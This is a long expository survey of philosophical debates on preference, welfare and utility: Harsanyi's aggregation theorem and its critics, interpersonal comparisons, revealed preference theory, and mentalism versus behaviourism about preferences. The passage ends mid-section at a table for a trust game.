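Hausman and Michael McPherson have defended the claim that preferences can be evidence of welfare, though Hausman doesn't think that satisfying preferences is what makes people better off. If people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what will benefit them, we can learn what is good for them from what they prefer. This holds whichever theory of welfare is true.

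On the preference-satisfaction theory, an umbrella is better for a shopper than a raincoat because she prefers the umbrella. On the evidential view, she prefers it because she has judged, probably correctly, that it will be better for her. Both views support letting her choose, and both predict that people will usually choose what improves their lives, so the 83% agreement between choice and expected happiness isn't evidence for one over the other.

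We can also use the evidential view to identify when preferences are a poor guide to welfare. Ana isn't trying to benefit herself, so we can't infer from her choice that giving is better for her. The hiker is trying to benefit herself but is wrong about the water. Hausman accepts that people often fail to meet his conditions.

Fumagalli thinks this seriously limits the view, because we need to know something about what welfare is to check whether a person is a good judge of her own. Hausman replies that we know enough without a complete theory, since health, happiness and enjoyment generally make people better off. We can tell from this that the hiker made a mistake. But some students in Benjamin and colleagues' survey would choose a practical career although they expected to be happier following an interest, and Hausman's generalizations don't settle whether they would be choosing well.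 If only happiness matters, they would be choosing what they expect to be worse for them, but if control over one's life matters too, some of them may be choosing well.

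## Can expected utility measure and add up people's welfare?

A person's preferences can correctly rank outcomes by how good they are for her without showing how much better one is than another. Suppose Mira cares only about her own welfare and makes no mistakes about it. Her utilities then rank worlds in the same order as her welfare does. To add her welfare to other people's, we also need to know how much better off she is in one world than in another. Differences in her utility describe which gambles she would take, and they measure differences in her welfare only if we make a further assumption.

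### Bernoulli's Hypothesis

Many economists assume that Mira's expected-utility function is u = aw + b, where w is her welfare, a is a positive number and b is any number. This amounts to assuming that risk to her welfare is neither good nor bad in itself, so only the expected welfare of a gamble matters. Broome calls this Bernoulli's Hypothesis.

He thinks the hypothesis is implausible. Suppose the goodness of someone's day is the number of hours she spends on deep problems in philosophy. The hypothesis implies that one hour for certain is as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. But the certain hour may well be better, because it involves no risk.

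Daniel Bernoulli allowed people to be cautious about money, but he seems to have assumed that they should still go by the average benefit. Broome says it would have been easy to allow caution about benefit too, but apparently nobody did so for two centuries, and expected utility theory fell into disrepute because Bernoulli's assumption was so unattractive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern revived the theory with axioms that do not mention welfare and do not support the assumption. Broome suspects that economists kept the assumption because "utility" had two meanings. An expected-utility maximiser is by definition neutral about risk to her utility, and economists also used "utility" to mean her welfare.

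### The same choices on another scale

Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 that we could describe a person's behaviour just as accurately with the square of her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. We would then say that she maximises the expected square root of the new number. The original scale makes her choices easier to describe, but Arrow saw no ethical significance in that convenience.

Suppose that Mira's welfare on some scale w could be 0, 4 or 9, and that she chooses among gambles by the expected value of u = √w:

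| Option | Expected w | Expected √w |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for certain | 4 | 2 |
| Even chance of 0 or 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

She takes the certain 4. Perhaps w measures her welfare, and she accepts less of it on average to avoid the risk. Or perhaps √w measures her welfare, and she is neutral about risk. In that case, going from 0 to 4 improves her life by two units and going from 4 to 9 improves it by only one, so the gamble gives her less welfare on average than the certain 4.

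Offering her more gambles would not help us decide, because both explanations imply that she ranks every gamble by its expected √w. For example, she is indifferent between getting 4 for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of 9 and a one-third chance of 0. If w is her welfare, she is willing to give up two units of expected welfare for certainty, since the gamble has an expected w of 6. If √w is her welfare, the two options have the same expected welfare. To tell the explanations apart, we would need evidence from something other than her choices among gambles about how large the differences in her welfare are.

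The choice of scale matters when an official has to distribute welfare between two people. Suppose that both choose among gambles as Mira does, and that w is comparable between them:

| Distribution | Sum of w | Sum of √w |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | 9 | 3 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4 |

The official chooses the unequal distribution if he maximises the sum of w, and the equal one if he maximises the sum of √w. Arrow complained that using the utility scale for such decisions would let "the tastes of individuals for gambling" govern how society distributes its income.

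An official who prefers (4, 4) may be a utilitarian who thinks √w measures welfare. Or he may be a prioritarian, who thinks a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. If he measures welfare by w, he can add up √w because the square root gives less weight to each further unit of welfare.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects, but he didn't argue for summing in particular. Nor did Mill. John Harsanyi tried to supply the missing argument in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He stated his premises in terms of preferences, but Broome restates them in terms of what is better:

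1. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for her satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall also satisfies those axioms.
3. If two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

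For each person i of n people, let ui be a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles by how good they are for that person. Let V be a function whose expected value ranks gambles by how good they are overall. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is that V = a1u1 + ... + anun + b for some positive weights a1, ..., an and some constant b.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove a simple case in which two people, whom we can call Ruth and Tom, each get a piece of fruit. For both, a banana is best, with a utility of 1, and a coconut is worst, with a utility of 0. Suppose that an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ruth and a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Tom. We want to know how good it is overall to give Ruth the apple and Tom the strawberry.

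1. Let V be 1 when both get bananas and 0 when both get coconuts.
2. Compare two lotteries. In the first, a coin toss determines whether Ruth gets an apple and Tom a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the second, it determines whether Ruth gets an apple and Tom a coconut, or Ruth gets a coconut and Tom a strawberry. Both lotteries give Ruth an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and both give Tom an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. They are equally good for each person, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall.
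3. The lotteries must therefore have the same expected V. Writing Ruth's fruit first, ½V(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry). So V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry).
4. An apple is as good for Ruth as a 60% chance of a banana with a coconut as the alternative. If Tom gets a coconut either way, the Pareto principle implies that the two are also equally good overall. So V(apple, coconut) = 0.6r, where r is the value of V when Ruth gets a banana and Tom a coconut. Similarly, V(coconut, strawberry) = 0.5t, where t is the value when Tom gets the banana.
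5. Therefore V(apple, strawberry) = 0.6r + 0.5t, which is a weighted sum of their utilities.

The premises do not determine the weights. If both get bananas, V = r + t = 1, but r could be 0.5 or 0.9. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore describes Harsanyi's conclusion as "weighted utilitarian". We can remove the weights by rescaling each person's utilities, but that doesn't show we have given everyone's welfare equal weight.

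Some critics reject a premise. Ruth and Tom's first lottery gives them either both something they like or both a coconut, while the second always gives one of them a coconut and the other something better. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first lottery, although it is no better for either of them. Włodek Rabinowicz gives up the Pareto principle for gambles. Peter Diamond instead objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to what is better overall. In an example from *VNM expected utility theory*, a parent thinks it equally good for her son or her daughter to get a free car, but prefers to toss a coin because that would be fair. If the two results are equally good, the coin toss can't have a higher expected value than either of them.

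The theorem also links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality, which Broome finds surprising. Suppose that a gamble is good for Ruth or Tom in proportion to its expected √w. If we give the two people equal weight, the overall value of a distribution is √w1 + √w2, so (4, 4) is better than (9, 0). The same function that makes it bad for one person to face risk to w also makes it bad for w to be unequal between two people. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve think we should treat risk and inequality differently, because fairness matters when one person gains at another's expense but not when someone takes a risk with her own welfare. Broome replies that anyone who thinks so must say which of Harsanyi's premises is false.

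### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism. Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but disagreed that it supported utilitarianism, because Harsanyi had shown only that overall value is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Sen complained in 1986 that there was "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum Harsanyi had shown to be social welfare. In the example of Ruth and Tom, if w measures welfare, √w1 + √w2 is a sum of utilities but not of welfare.

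Weymark added that the sum itself depends on an arbitrary choice of how to represent people's preferences. If we replace each person's utility with its square, the new numbers still rank her outcomes correctly. But the same overall ranking is now given by the sum of the new numbers' square roots, so it is no longer linear in people's utilities.

Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to use von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities to represent people's interests while refusing to call them welfare. He called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation". But prioritarians have a reason not to call these utilities welfare. They think that w represents how much welfare a person has, and √w how much that welfare counts. Harsanyi had also argued in 1975 that, because a von Neumann-Morgenstern function is a cardinal utility function, it must indicate the "subjective importance" that a person gives to her goals.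 Broome thinks this argument relies on a misunderstanding of the word "utility".

Broome offers Harsanyi a better argument. He suggests that calling one amount of welfare greater than another means that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. For Mira, a certain 4 is better than an even chance of 0 or 9. The loss from 4 to 0 therefore counts for more than the gain from 4 to 9, so we might conclude that the loss is the larger change in welfare. Her utilities imply the same, since √w falls by two from 4 to 0 and rises by one from 4 to 9.

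Broome admits that this argument is weak by itself, since the gamble may be worse only because risk is bad. He thinks Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it. Given the theorem's premises, the same utilities also determine how much gains and losses count when they go to different people. If the step from 0 to 4 counts for more than the step from 4 to 9 both within one life and between two people, it is more plausible that it is the larger step. A prioritarian can still say that the step from 4 to 9 is larger but matters less. According to Broome, the prioritarian then has to explain what he means by an amount of welfare.

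In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nebel disagrees with Broome's view that ethical judgements help determine our measure of good. He is inclined to think there is some independent way to compare people's welfare, which would let us discover how much welfare people have before deciding how much it should count. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it provided a compelling normative case for Harsanyi's interpretation.

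### A dispute about a word?

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). She argues that "well-being" probably had no single precise scale before decision theory. People agreed roughly on which lives were better, but their use of the word did not determine all the ratios between differences in well-being.

Greaves compares this to asking whether a cubic package that is twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. People can use "bigger" for cubes without having settled on either meaning. Greaves thinks Harsanyi could similarly make "well-being" more precise by stipulating that its scale is that of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. His theorem would then support weighted utilitarianism in that precise sense, and there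 would be no earlier, equally precise utilitarianism that he had failed to prove.

This defence depends on whether the word already had another scale. Greaves considers three candidates. A hedonist might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states. He might instead find that happiness depends on a physical quantity in the brain, such as how often certain neurons fire, and use that. Or if a life's value were the sum of separate contributions from health, education and so on, the requirement that they add up would determine a scale. Greaves doubts that these contributions are so independent. She also sees no reason why a count of levels or neural firings should match how much a change matters to someone, whereas a scale based on judgements about which gambles are better must be connected to that. She considers her conclusion tentative.

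Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, instead take up Sen's demand for an independent concept of utility. They start with a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks risk-free outcomes by the sum. They assume only that this measure ranks each person's outcomes in the same order as her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. The two measures could still differ on how much better one outcome is than another.

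Their main assumption is that the utilitarian can extend her ranking to gambles in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and treats gambles as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that her extended ranking orders gambles by a weighted sum of people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. She therefore ranks riskless outcomes both by total welfare and by this weighted sum. If the possible outcomes are varied enough, the two rankings can agree only if each person's welfare is a positive affine transformation of that person's utility.

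The example with w and √w shows why. If the utilitarian measures welfare by w, she ranks (8, 0), (0, 8) and (4, 4) equally, because each adds up to 8. If both people choose among gambles by expected √w, then by Harsanyi's theorem she must rank distributions by a weighted sum of √w1 and √w2. She can rank (8, 0) and (0, 8) equally only if the weights are the same. But then (4, 4) ranks above the other two, since with weights of 1 it gets 4 and they get about 2.8. The extension that Fleurbaey and Mongin assume is therefore impossible when welfare is w and utility is √w.

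A utilitarian who believes that welfare is w could respond by ranking gambles by their expected total of w. She would then rather give Mira a two-thirds chance of 9 than a certain 4, although Mira is indifferent between them and nobody else is affected. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would defend dismissing their assumption as irrelevant to utilitarian ethics, but they allow that someone might reject the axioms or the Pareto principle on their merits. A utilitarian who thinks people are mistaken to be cautious about their own welfare would have a reason to do so. Greaves objects more fundamentally that Fleurbaey and Mongin assume welfare has a precise meaning that does not depend on gambles, which is the very point in doubt.

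Greaves seems right that some of the dispute is verbal. Suppose two officials accept Harsanyi's premises, agree that gambles are better for each person according to expected √w, and give everyone's √w equal weight. They will make the same choice in every case, even if one identifies welfare with √w and calls himself a utilitarian, while the other identifies it with w and calls himself a prioritarian. But a third official may think that the even chance of 0 or 9 is better for Mira than the certain 4, because its expected w is higher. If he also accepts Harsanyi's premises and gives everyone's w equal weight, he must prefer (9, 0) to (4, 4). He disagrees with the other two about what is good for people, so redefining "welfare" would not settle their dispute.

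The choice of meaning also affects what prioritarians claim. In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) distinguishes giving priority to people with less welfare, understood as a primitive quantity, from giving priority to people with less von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. She argues that the ordinary intuition in favour of the worse off does not support the second view. For Ruth and Tom, the second view would apply a further concave function to √w before adding, so its defenders would have to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

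### Comparing one person with another

Even if utility measures each person's welfare on a scale with an arbitrary unit and zero, we can't add people's utilities without first choosing a unit for each person. The total depends on those units, and people's choices don't determine which ones to use. The choice of zero matters less for sums. Adding 100 to all Ruth's utilities raises every total by 100, so the best option stays the same as long as the same people exist in every option. But it can change whether Ruth appears better or worse off than Tom, which matters to anyone who wants to help the worst off.

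In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins argued that every mind is inscrutable to others, so comparing welfare between people is impossible or at least unscientific. Yew-Kwang Ng disagrees in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. He thinks most people would accept that your preference for a harmless ant bite over being thrown into boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as his own preference for not being bitten by an ant. This is good evidence that we can sometimes compare the strength of different people's preferences, but it doesn't give us a unit for less extreme cases.

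Ng's unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, an idea Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881. Edgeworth took it as a first principle that these increases are equal for everyone. Ng derives their equality from the principle that society is better off if at least half the population perceives an improvement and nobody else perceives a loss. A change too small for one half to notice can therefore never outweigh a change that the other half does notice, whoever is in each half. Ng combines many such changes to show that society can take two units from any person and give them to any other without becoming better or worse.

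Ng's method would give Sen an independent measure of welfare, and we could then test Bernoulli's Hypothesis against it. But Greaves's doubt about counting levels of happiness applies to this method too. If Ruth can distinguish ten levels of pain and Tom only five, her relief counts for twice as much, although her pain may matter no more than his.

Harsanyi also argued for utilitarianism by imagining an impartial observer who chooses between societies as if she had an equal chance of being each person in them. In the version Greaves gives, the observer ranks pairs of an outcome and an identity, such as being Ruth with an apple or being Tom with a strawberry. Her preferences among gambles over these pairs put everyone's utilities on one scale. But to form those preferences, she has to compare being Ruth with being Tom, so the argument assumes that such comparisons are possible.

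McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, also begin with comparisons between people. They combine comparisons within and between lives into a single ranking and prove that this ranking determines what is better for society. Their theorems do not require expected utility theory, so someone who rejects its axioms can still use this part of Harsanyi's approach.

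### Normalised utilities

We can also normalise people's utilities by choosing a unit and a zero for each person by the same rule. In *VNM expected utility theory*, Academian mentions a simple rule that gives everyone, in some chosen situation, a utility of 1 for a dollar and 0 for no dollar. The sums are then well defined, but they treat a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor. Greaves calls it a platitude that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

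Other rules use the options under consideration. Suppose that Lena and Omar must jointly choose one of four charities. We could set each person's least preferred charity at 0 and most preferred at 1, which gives their utilities in the table. Or we could give both the same variance, a measure of how far their utilities spread around the average. To do this, we divide Lena's utilities by their standard deviation, about 0.42, and Omar's by his, which is 0.5:

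| Charity | Lena | Omar | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

They choose B if the ranges are made equal and A if the variances are. Lena's utilities are mostly close together, so equalising the variances stretches the gap between A and the rest. Nothing in either person's preferences among gambles makes one rule correct.

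Neither rule measures how much people stand to gain or lose. Suppose Lena and Omar must choose between two options. In the first, an ant bites Lena, and in the second, someone throws Omar into boiling water. If we scale each person's utilities to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, each person has a utility of 1 for the option that spares them and −1 for the other. Both options then have a total utility of 0, although the second is far worse for welfare.

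The rule did, however, give Lena and Omar equal influence. This is why Academian interprets adding normalised utilities as a way to share power over decisions rather than welfare.

Maximising total utility in a single decision may be unfair even as a way of sharing power. Academian discusses an example from Stuart Armstrong that compares two projects in a world of six billion people. The first gives everyone one unit of utility. The second gives slightly over twelve billion units to one person chosen at random and takes one unit from everyone else, so its total is slightly higher. Academian regards the second project as an unfair distribution of power, which a person could reasonably give a low utility in her own ranking.

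## Is a preference a state of mind or a pattern of choice?

An economist who writes that a shopper prefers bread to milk may mean that the shopper values the bread more, or only that she buys it when she could have had the milk. Mentalism is the view that the preferences in economic models are real states of mind. Behaviourism, in this debate, is the view that they are only concise descriptions of what people choose. Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that behaviourism is a claim about a technical term. A behaviourist can therefore still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean it in the ordinary sense.

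Behaviourists draw on revealed preference theory, the mathematics of when a set of purchases can be represented by a utility function, but mentalists can use the same mathematics.

### From purchases to utility functions

Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to rebuild the theory of demand by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He started with what a shopper buys instead of assuming that she ranks bundles of goods. If she buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, economists now say that she reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's main assumption, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she never also reveals a preference for the second over the first.

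Suppose a shopper buys only bread and milk. In the first week, bread costs 2 a kilo and milk costs 1 a litre, and she buys 4 kilos of bread and 1 litre of milk, or (4, 1). In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys (1, 4).

| Week | Prices of bread and milk | She buys | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 6 | 9 |

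Each week she spends 9 on one bundle although the other costs only 6, so she violates the weak axiom. No utility function that rises with both goods fits her purchases. In the first week, she could have bought (1, 4) and spent the remaining 3 on another 1.5 kilos of bread. If her purchase maximised such a function, (4, 1) would have at least as much utility as (2.5, 4), and therefore more than (1, 4). By the same reasoning for the second week, (1, 4) would have more utility than (4, 1), which is a contradiction. The argument needs the assumption that utility rises with both goods, because a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any purchases.

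The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so it misses longer cycles. Suppose another shopper buys three goods over three weeks, choosing A = (2, 1, 0), then B = (0, 2, 1), then C = (1, 0, 2):

| Week | Prices | She buys | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 2) | A | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 1) | B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | (1, 2, 2) | C | 4 | 6 | 5 |

No two of these purchases contradict each other. When she buys A she could have afforded B, but when she buys B she can't afford A, and the same holds for the other pairs. Yet she reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A, so no utility function that rises with all three goods fits her purchases. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which rules out such cycles of any length. He showed that a theory of demand based on it has the same implications as one based on ordinal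 utility. Samuelson's assumptions had yielded all but one of those implications, and in 1938 he doubted that the missing one was important. According to Beck, after Houthakker's proof Samuelson said he had always wanted a theory with the full implications of ordinal utility.

Houthakker's result concerns what a consumer would buy at every combination of prices, and nobody has records like that. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases, provided the list contains no cycle in which the shopper passes over a strictly cheaper bundle. A third shopper faces the first shopper's prices but buys more of whichever good is cheaper, choosing (2, 5) in the first week and (5, 2) in the second. Each week she spends 9, and the other week's bundle would have cost her 12, so her purchases are consistent.

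Afriat built the function from the cost of each bundle at each week's prices. In this simple case, the utility of x kilos of bread and y litres of milk is the smaller of 2x + y and x + 2y. Both of her purchases have a utility of 9. In the first week she can't afford any bundle for which 2x + y is more than 9, so no bundle she can afford has a higher utility. The same is true of x + 2y in the second week. When purchases are less symmetrical, Afriat's method multiplies each week's costs by a positive number and adds a constant before taking the smallest.

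Other functions fit her purchases too, including one of the form x^r + y^r with r about 0.24. On the first function, 9 litres of milk and no bread is just as good as the bundle she bought in the first week, while on the second it is worse. Two purchases aren't enough to determine which function is right. Economists narrow the range by observing more purchases, or by assuming a particular form for the function and estimating its parameters. They then use the function to predict what people will buy on new budgets. Beck remarks that a programme that began as an attempt to eliminate utility ended up with tools for deriving utility functions.

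### Measuring inconsistency

These tests don't distinguish a small inconsistency from a large one, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly purchases fail them. It takes a fraction e and counts a purchase as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost less than e times what the shopper spent. The efficiency index is the largest e, up to 1, at which no cycles remain. For the first shopper it is 2/3, because each time she spent 9, the bundle she passed over cost 6. For the shopper with three goods it is 4/5.

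Economists often interpret the shortfall from 1 as the share of her budget that the shopper wasted. If the first shopper's utility is the smaller of 2x + y and x + 2y, each bundle she bought has a utility of 6. Each week she could have got the same utility by spending 6 on the other bundle instead of 9 on the one she bought, so she wasted a third of her budget.

Two purchases are a weak test of whether a shopper's choices follow a ranking. If the first shopper had picked a random point on her budget line each week, she would have had a one-in-three chance each time of picking a bundle she could also afford in the other week. She would violate the weak axiom only if this happened in both weeks, so a shopper with no ranking would pass eight times out of nine. Researchers therefore observe many choices per person.

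Suppose a researcher asks someone to divide each of 20 budgets between two accounts, and a coin toss decides which account pays out. If her choices score 0.88 on the efficiency index, the contradictions in them disappear once the researcher ignores every bundle that cost 88% or more of what she spent.

We can't tell from a low score what went wrong. The first shopper may have had guests who wanted bread, may have misread a price, or may have no stable ranking of bread and milk. A high score also has more than one explanation, since a shopper who habitually spent half her budget on each good would make perfectly consistent purchases without comparing bundles.

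### The rival accounts

Beck distinguishes three meanings of "revealed preference theory": the mathematical programme from Samuelson to Afriat, the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices. Only the third is behaviourism about preference.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a "mindless economics" in 2008. Dietrich and List (2016) criticise them in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* and attribute three claims to them: that choices are the only evidence for or against an economic theory, that two theories implying the same choices are the same theory, and that an economic theory should describe choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

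The claim about evidence is hard to defend. Sen described a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when offered only the medium and the small. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may want his host's approval, and we can't tell which from his choices at the table. A behaviourist can answer that the two motives would lead to different choices in some other situation, for example if he helped himself while the host was out of the room. But we could also ask him, and there seems to be no good reason to ignore what he says.

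Even if choices are the only evidence economists have about preferences, it does not follow that their theories are only about choices. Archaeologists rely mostly on pots and ruins, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, Dietrich and List say that an economist could rely entirely on choices and still take them as evidence of something in the chooser's mind.

Thoma (2021) gives a more moderate defence of behaviourism in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, one that does not deny that mental states exist or that they cause choices. She argues that people choose out of habit, impulse, duty or careful calculation, and that psychologists disagree about how these work. If an economist's preferences only describe choices, the same model applies to everyone who chooses consistently, whatever the cause, whereas a model that treats preferences as a particular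 kind of mental state applies only to people who have that state.

Daniel Hausman, by contrast, argued in 2012 that economists already treat preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative evaluations because they rank alternatives against one another in a way that influences choice. They are subjective because the agent ranks alternatives as she understands them, and total because they include everything that bears on her choice apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. A total evaluation need not be careful, so a ranking based on a whim still counts.

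Dietrich and List base their case for mentalism on functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays. Beliefs represent the world to the agent, and preferences motivate her to act. Almost every economic theory of individual choice includes something that plays this motivating role. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them, and Dietrich and List think economists should accept that preferences exist for the same reason, unless they have independent grounds to doubt their theories.

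Experiments have repeatedly found intransitive choices and violations of independence, which gives some economists grounds to doubt that people have the preference orderings the theory describes. Dietrich and List can reply that a theory may describe real mental states in an idealised way, just as an astronomer's model simplifies a planet. This reply is reasonable, but it means that their argument supports only the existence of something roughly like a preference ordering, and leaves open how close the resemblance is.

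Guala (2019) rejects both views in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*. He thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs. When we call salt soluble, we mean that something about it will make it dissolve in water, but we don't say what. Similarly, when we say that Tony prefers one restaurant to another, we mean that something about him will lead him to choose the first in certain circumstances, which include his beliefs.

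### Choices based on false beliefs

Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. If we infer that she prefers eating wasabi to leaving it, we will make bad predictions about what she does next time. Samuelson's theory avoided this problem by assuming that shoppers know what they are buying.

Guala gives an example in which two people with opposite preferences make the same choice. Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he wrongly believes Pizza Vesuvio is closed. We can infer their preferences from where they eat only if we know what they believe.

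A behaviourist might hope to infer beliefs from choices as well. Guala thinks this is circular, because we can infer beliefs from choices only if we already know the person's preferences. Savage's theorem partly answers this objection, because if someone ranks enough bets and her ranking satisfies his axioms, we can derive her probabilities and utilities together. But this works only if she understands the bets as we do. When Sam accepts what we call "wasabi if the coin lands heads", we still need to know whether she thinks the wasabi is avocado.

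Thoma accepts that economists need some information about beliefs. She proposes that they describe each option in a way that fits what the agent believes about it, including every feature the agent perceives that would affect the choice. On this approach, Sam chose to eat what she took to be avocado, and Tony chose the only restaurant he thought was open. Thoma says a preference can still be nothing more than a choice between options described in this way.

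This would not have satisfied a behaviourist who wanted to keep the mind out of economics altogether. Hausman also points out the awkward result that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, though nobody could tell this by watching them walk into the restaurant.

Beck objects to the requirement to include every feature that would make a difference. He asks why Tony's choice depends on whether the restaurant is open but not on the colour of its door. The obvious answer is that Tony's preferences depend only on the first. In that case, Thoma needs the same information as a mentalist and merely avoids calling it information about preferences.

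The objection is not decisive, because we can find out that a feature changes someone's choices without knowing why. A shopkeeper needs no theory of customers' motives to learn that they buy more from the front of the counter. But Beck shows that the two sides need much the same information to apply a model. Thoma's version is behaviourist about preferences and mentalist about beliefs, so it accommodates the wasabi case by giving up the simple idea that we can infer preferences directly from behaviour.

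### Can a preference explain a choice?

If my preference for the vegetarian dish is just my choosing it, the preference can't cause the choice, because nothing can cause itself. "I chose it because I preferred it" would then mean only that I chose it because I chose it. This is a problem for behaviourists, who identify preferences with patterns of choice, since economists do seem to use preferences to explain choices.

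Those who treat a preference as a pattern of choice can reply that relating one choice to a pattern explains that choice in a weak sense. In 1949 Ian Little compared the shopper's indifference map to a map of England. A cartographer draws the map using only the terrain, but the map still helps us understand it. Knowing that a customer always buys the cheaper brand makes today's purchase less surprising, but it doesn't tell us why she buys it.

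Some philosophers defend a causal version of behaviourism using the interventionist account of causation. On this account, X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else that affects Y, would change Y. Beck tests the idea on someone who chooses coffee over tea. If she satisfies the independence axiom, she will also choose a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads and nothing on tails over the same coin toss for tea. The behaviourist has to say that the first choice causes the second.

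But suppose we change only the first choice, by guiding her hand to the tea. She still likes coffee better, so she will still take the coin toss for coffee. If we changed her tastes instead, both choices would change. We would expect these results if the two choices had a common cause inside her, but not if one choice caused the other.

A better reply for the behaviourist is that the causes of choices lie in the agent's circumstances. On this view, "she prefers tea when she has a meeting" means that she chooses tea in those circumstances, and that arranging a meeting would cause her to choose it. This works for many cases, but less well when the circumstances include what someone expects. In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the Christmas fair. Tony thinks none of his neighbours will give, and regrets that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs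 and wouldn't give even if everyone else did.

The behaviourist can say that Tony gives when he expects others to give, and that Vince never does. But we can infer this from Tony's regret before either man has changed his behaviour. A mentalist can explain why the regret is evidence, since people regret missing what they want. According to Beck, the behaviourist has no explanation this simple. The behaviourist could point out that regretful people have often turned out to be willing givers, but would then be relying on a connection between feelings and choices without being able to say what it is.

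Guala's account of preferences as dispositions avoids the charge of circularity, because a disposition to choose something depends on facts about the agent that exist before she chooses. It doesn't explain how those facts produce the choice. Molière mocked a doctor who said opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, and "he chose it because he was disposed to" can be just as empty. Dispositions are useful because they let us generalise across different causes. After a bad pepperoni pizza, Tony refuses the next one because it turns his stomach, the one after that because he remembers being ill, and later ones out of habit. In each case, he prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

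The causes need not even be psychological. Guala describes a buyer comparing three cars, which rank from best to worst as X, Y, Z on comfort; Z, X, Y on speed; and Y, Z, X on price. To save effort, the buyer chooses between any two cars by picking the one that wins on more features. He therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A hiring committee can have the same intransitive pattern because its three members rank three candidates in different orders and university rules require a majority vote on each pair. Each member's ranking is transitive, so the intransitivity comes from the voting rule. Changing how we describe the cars might make the buyer consistent, but we would have to change the rules to make the committee consistent.

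Functionalists can reply that the committee's preference still plays the role of a preference, so it is mental in their sense. Guala thinks this use of "mental" is too broad to be useful unless a single science can explain the preferences of people, committees and animals, and he doubts that one can. Hausman accepts that committees and other agents without human minds can have preferences, and limits his own account to people. Guala and the functionalists both think that preferences are real and that different mechanisms can underlie them, so much of their remaining dispute is about how to use the word "mental".

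### Outcomes that the agent can't choose

Rosa has £10. She can keep it or pass it to Ben, in which case it grows to £30 and Ben decides whether to share it equally or take it all:

| What happens | Rosa gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa keeps the money | £10 | £0 |
| Rosa passes it on and Ben shares | £15 | £15 |
| Rosa passes it on and Ben takes everything | £0 | £30 |

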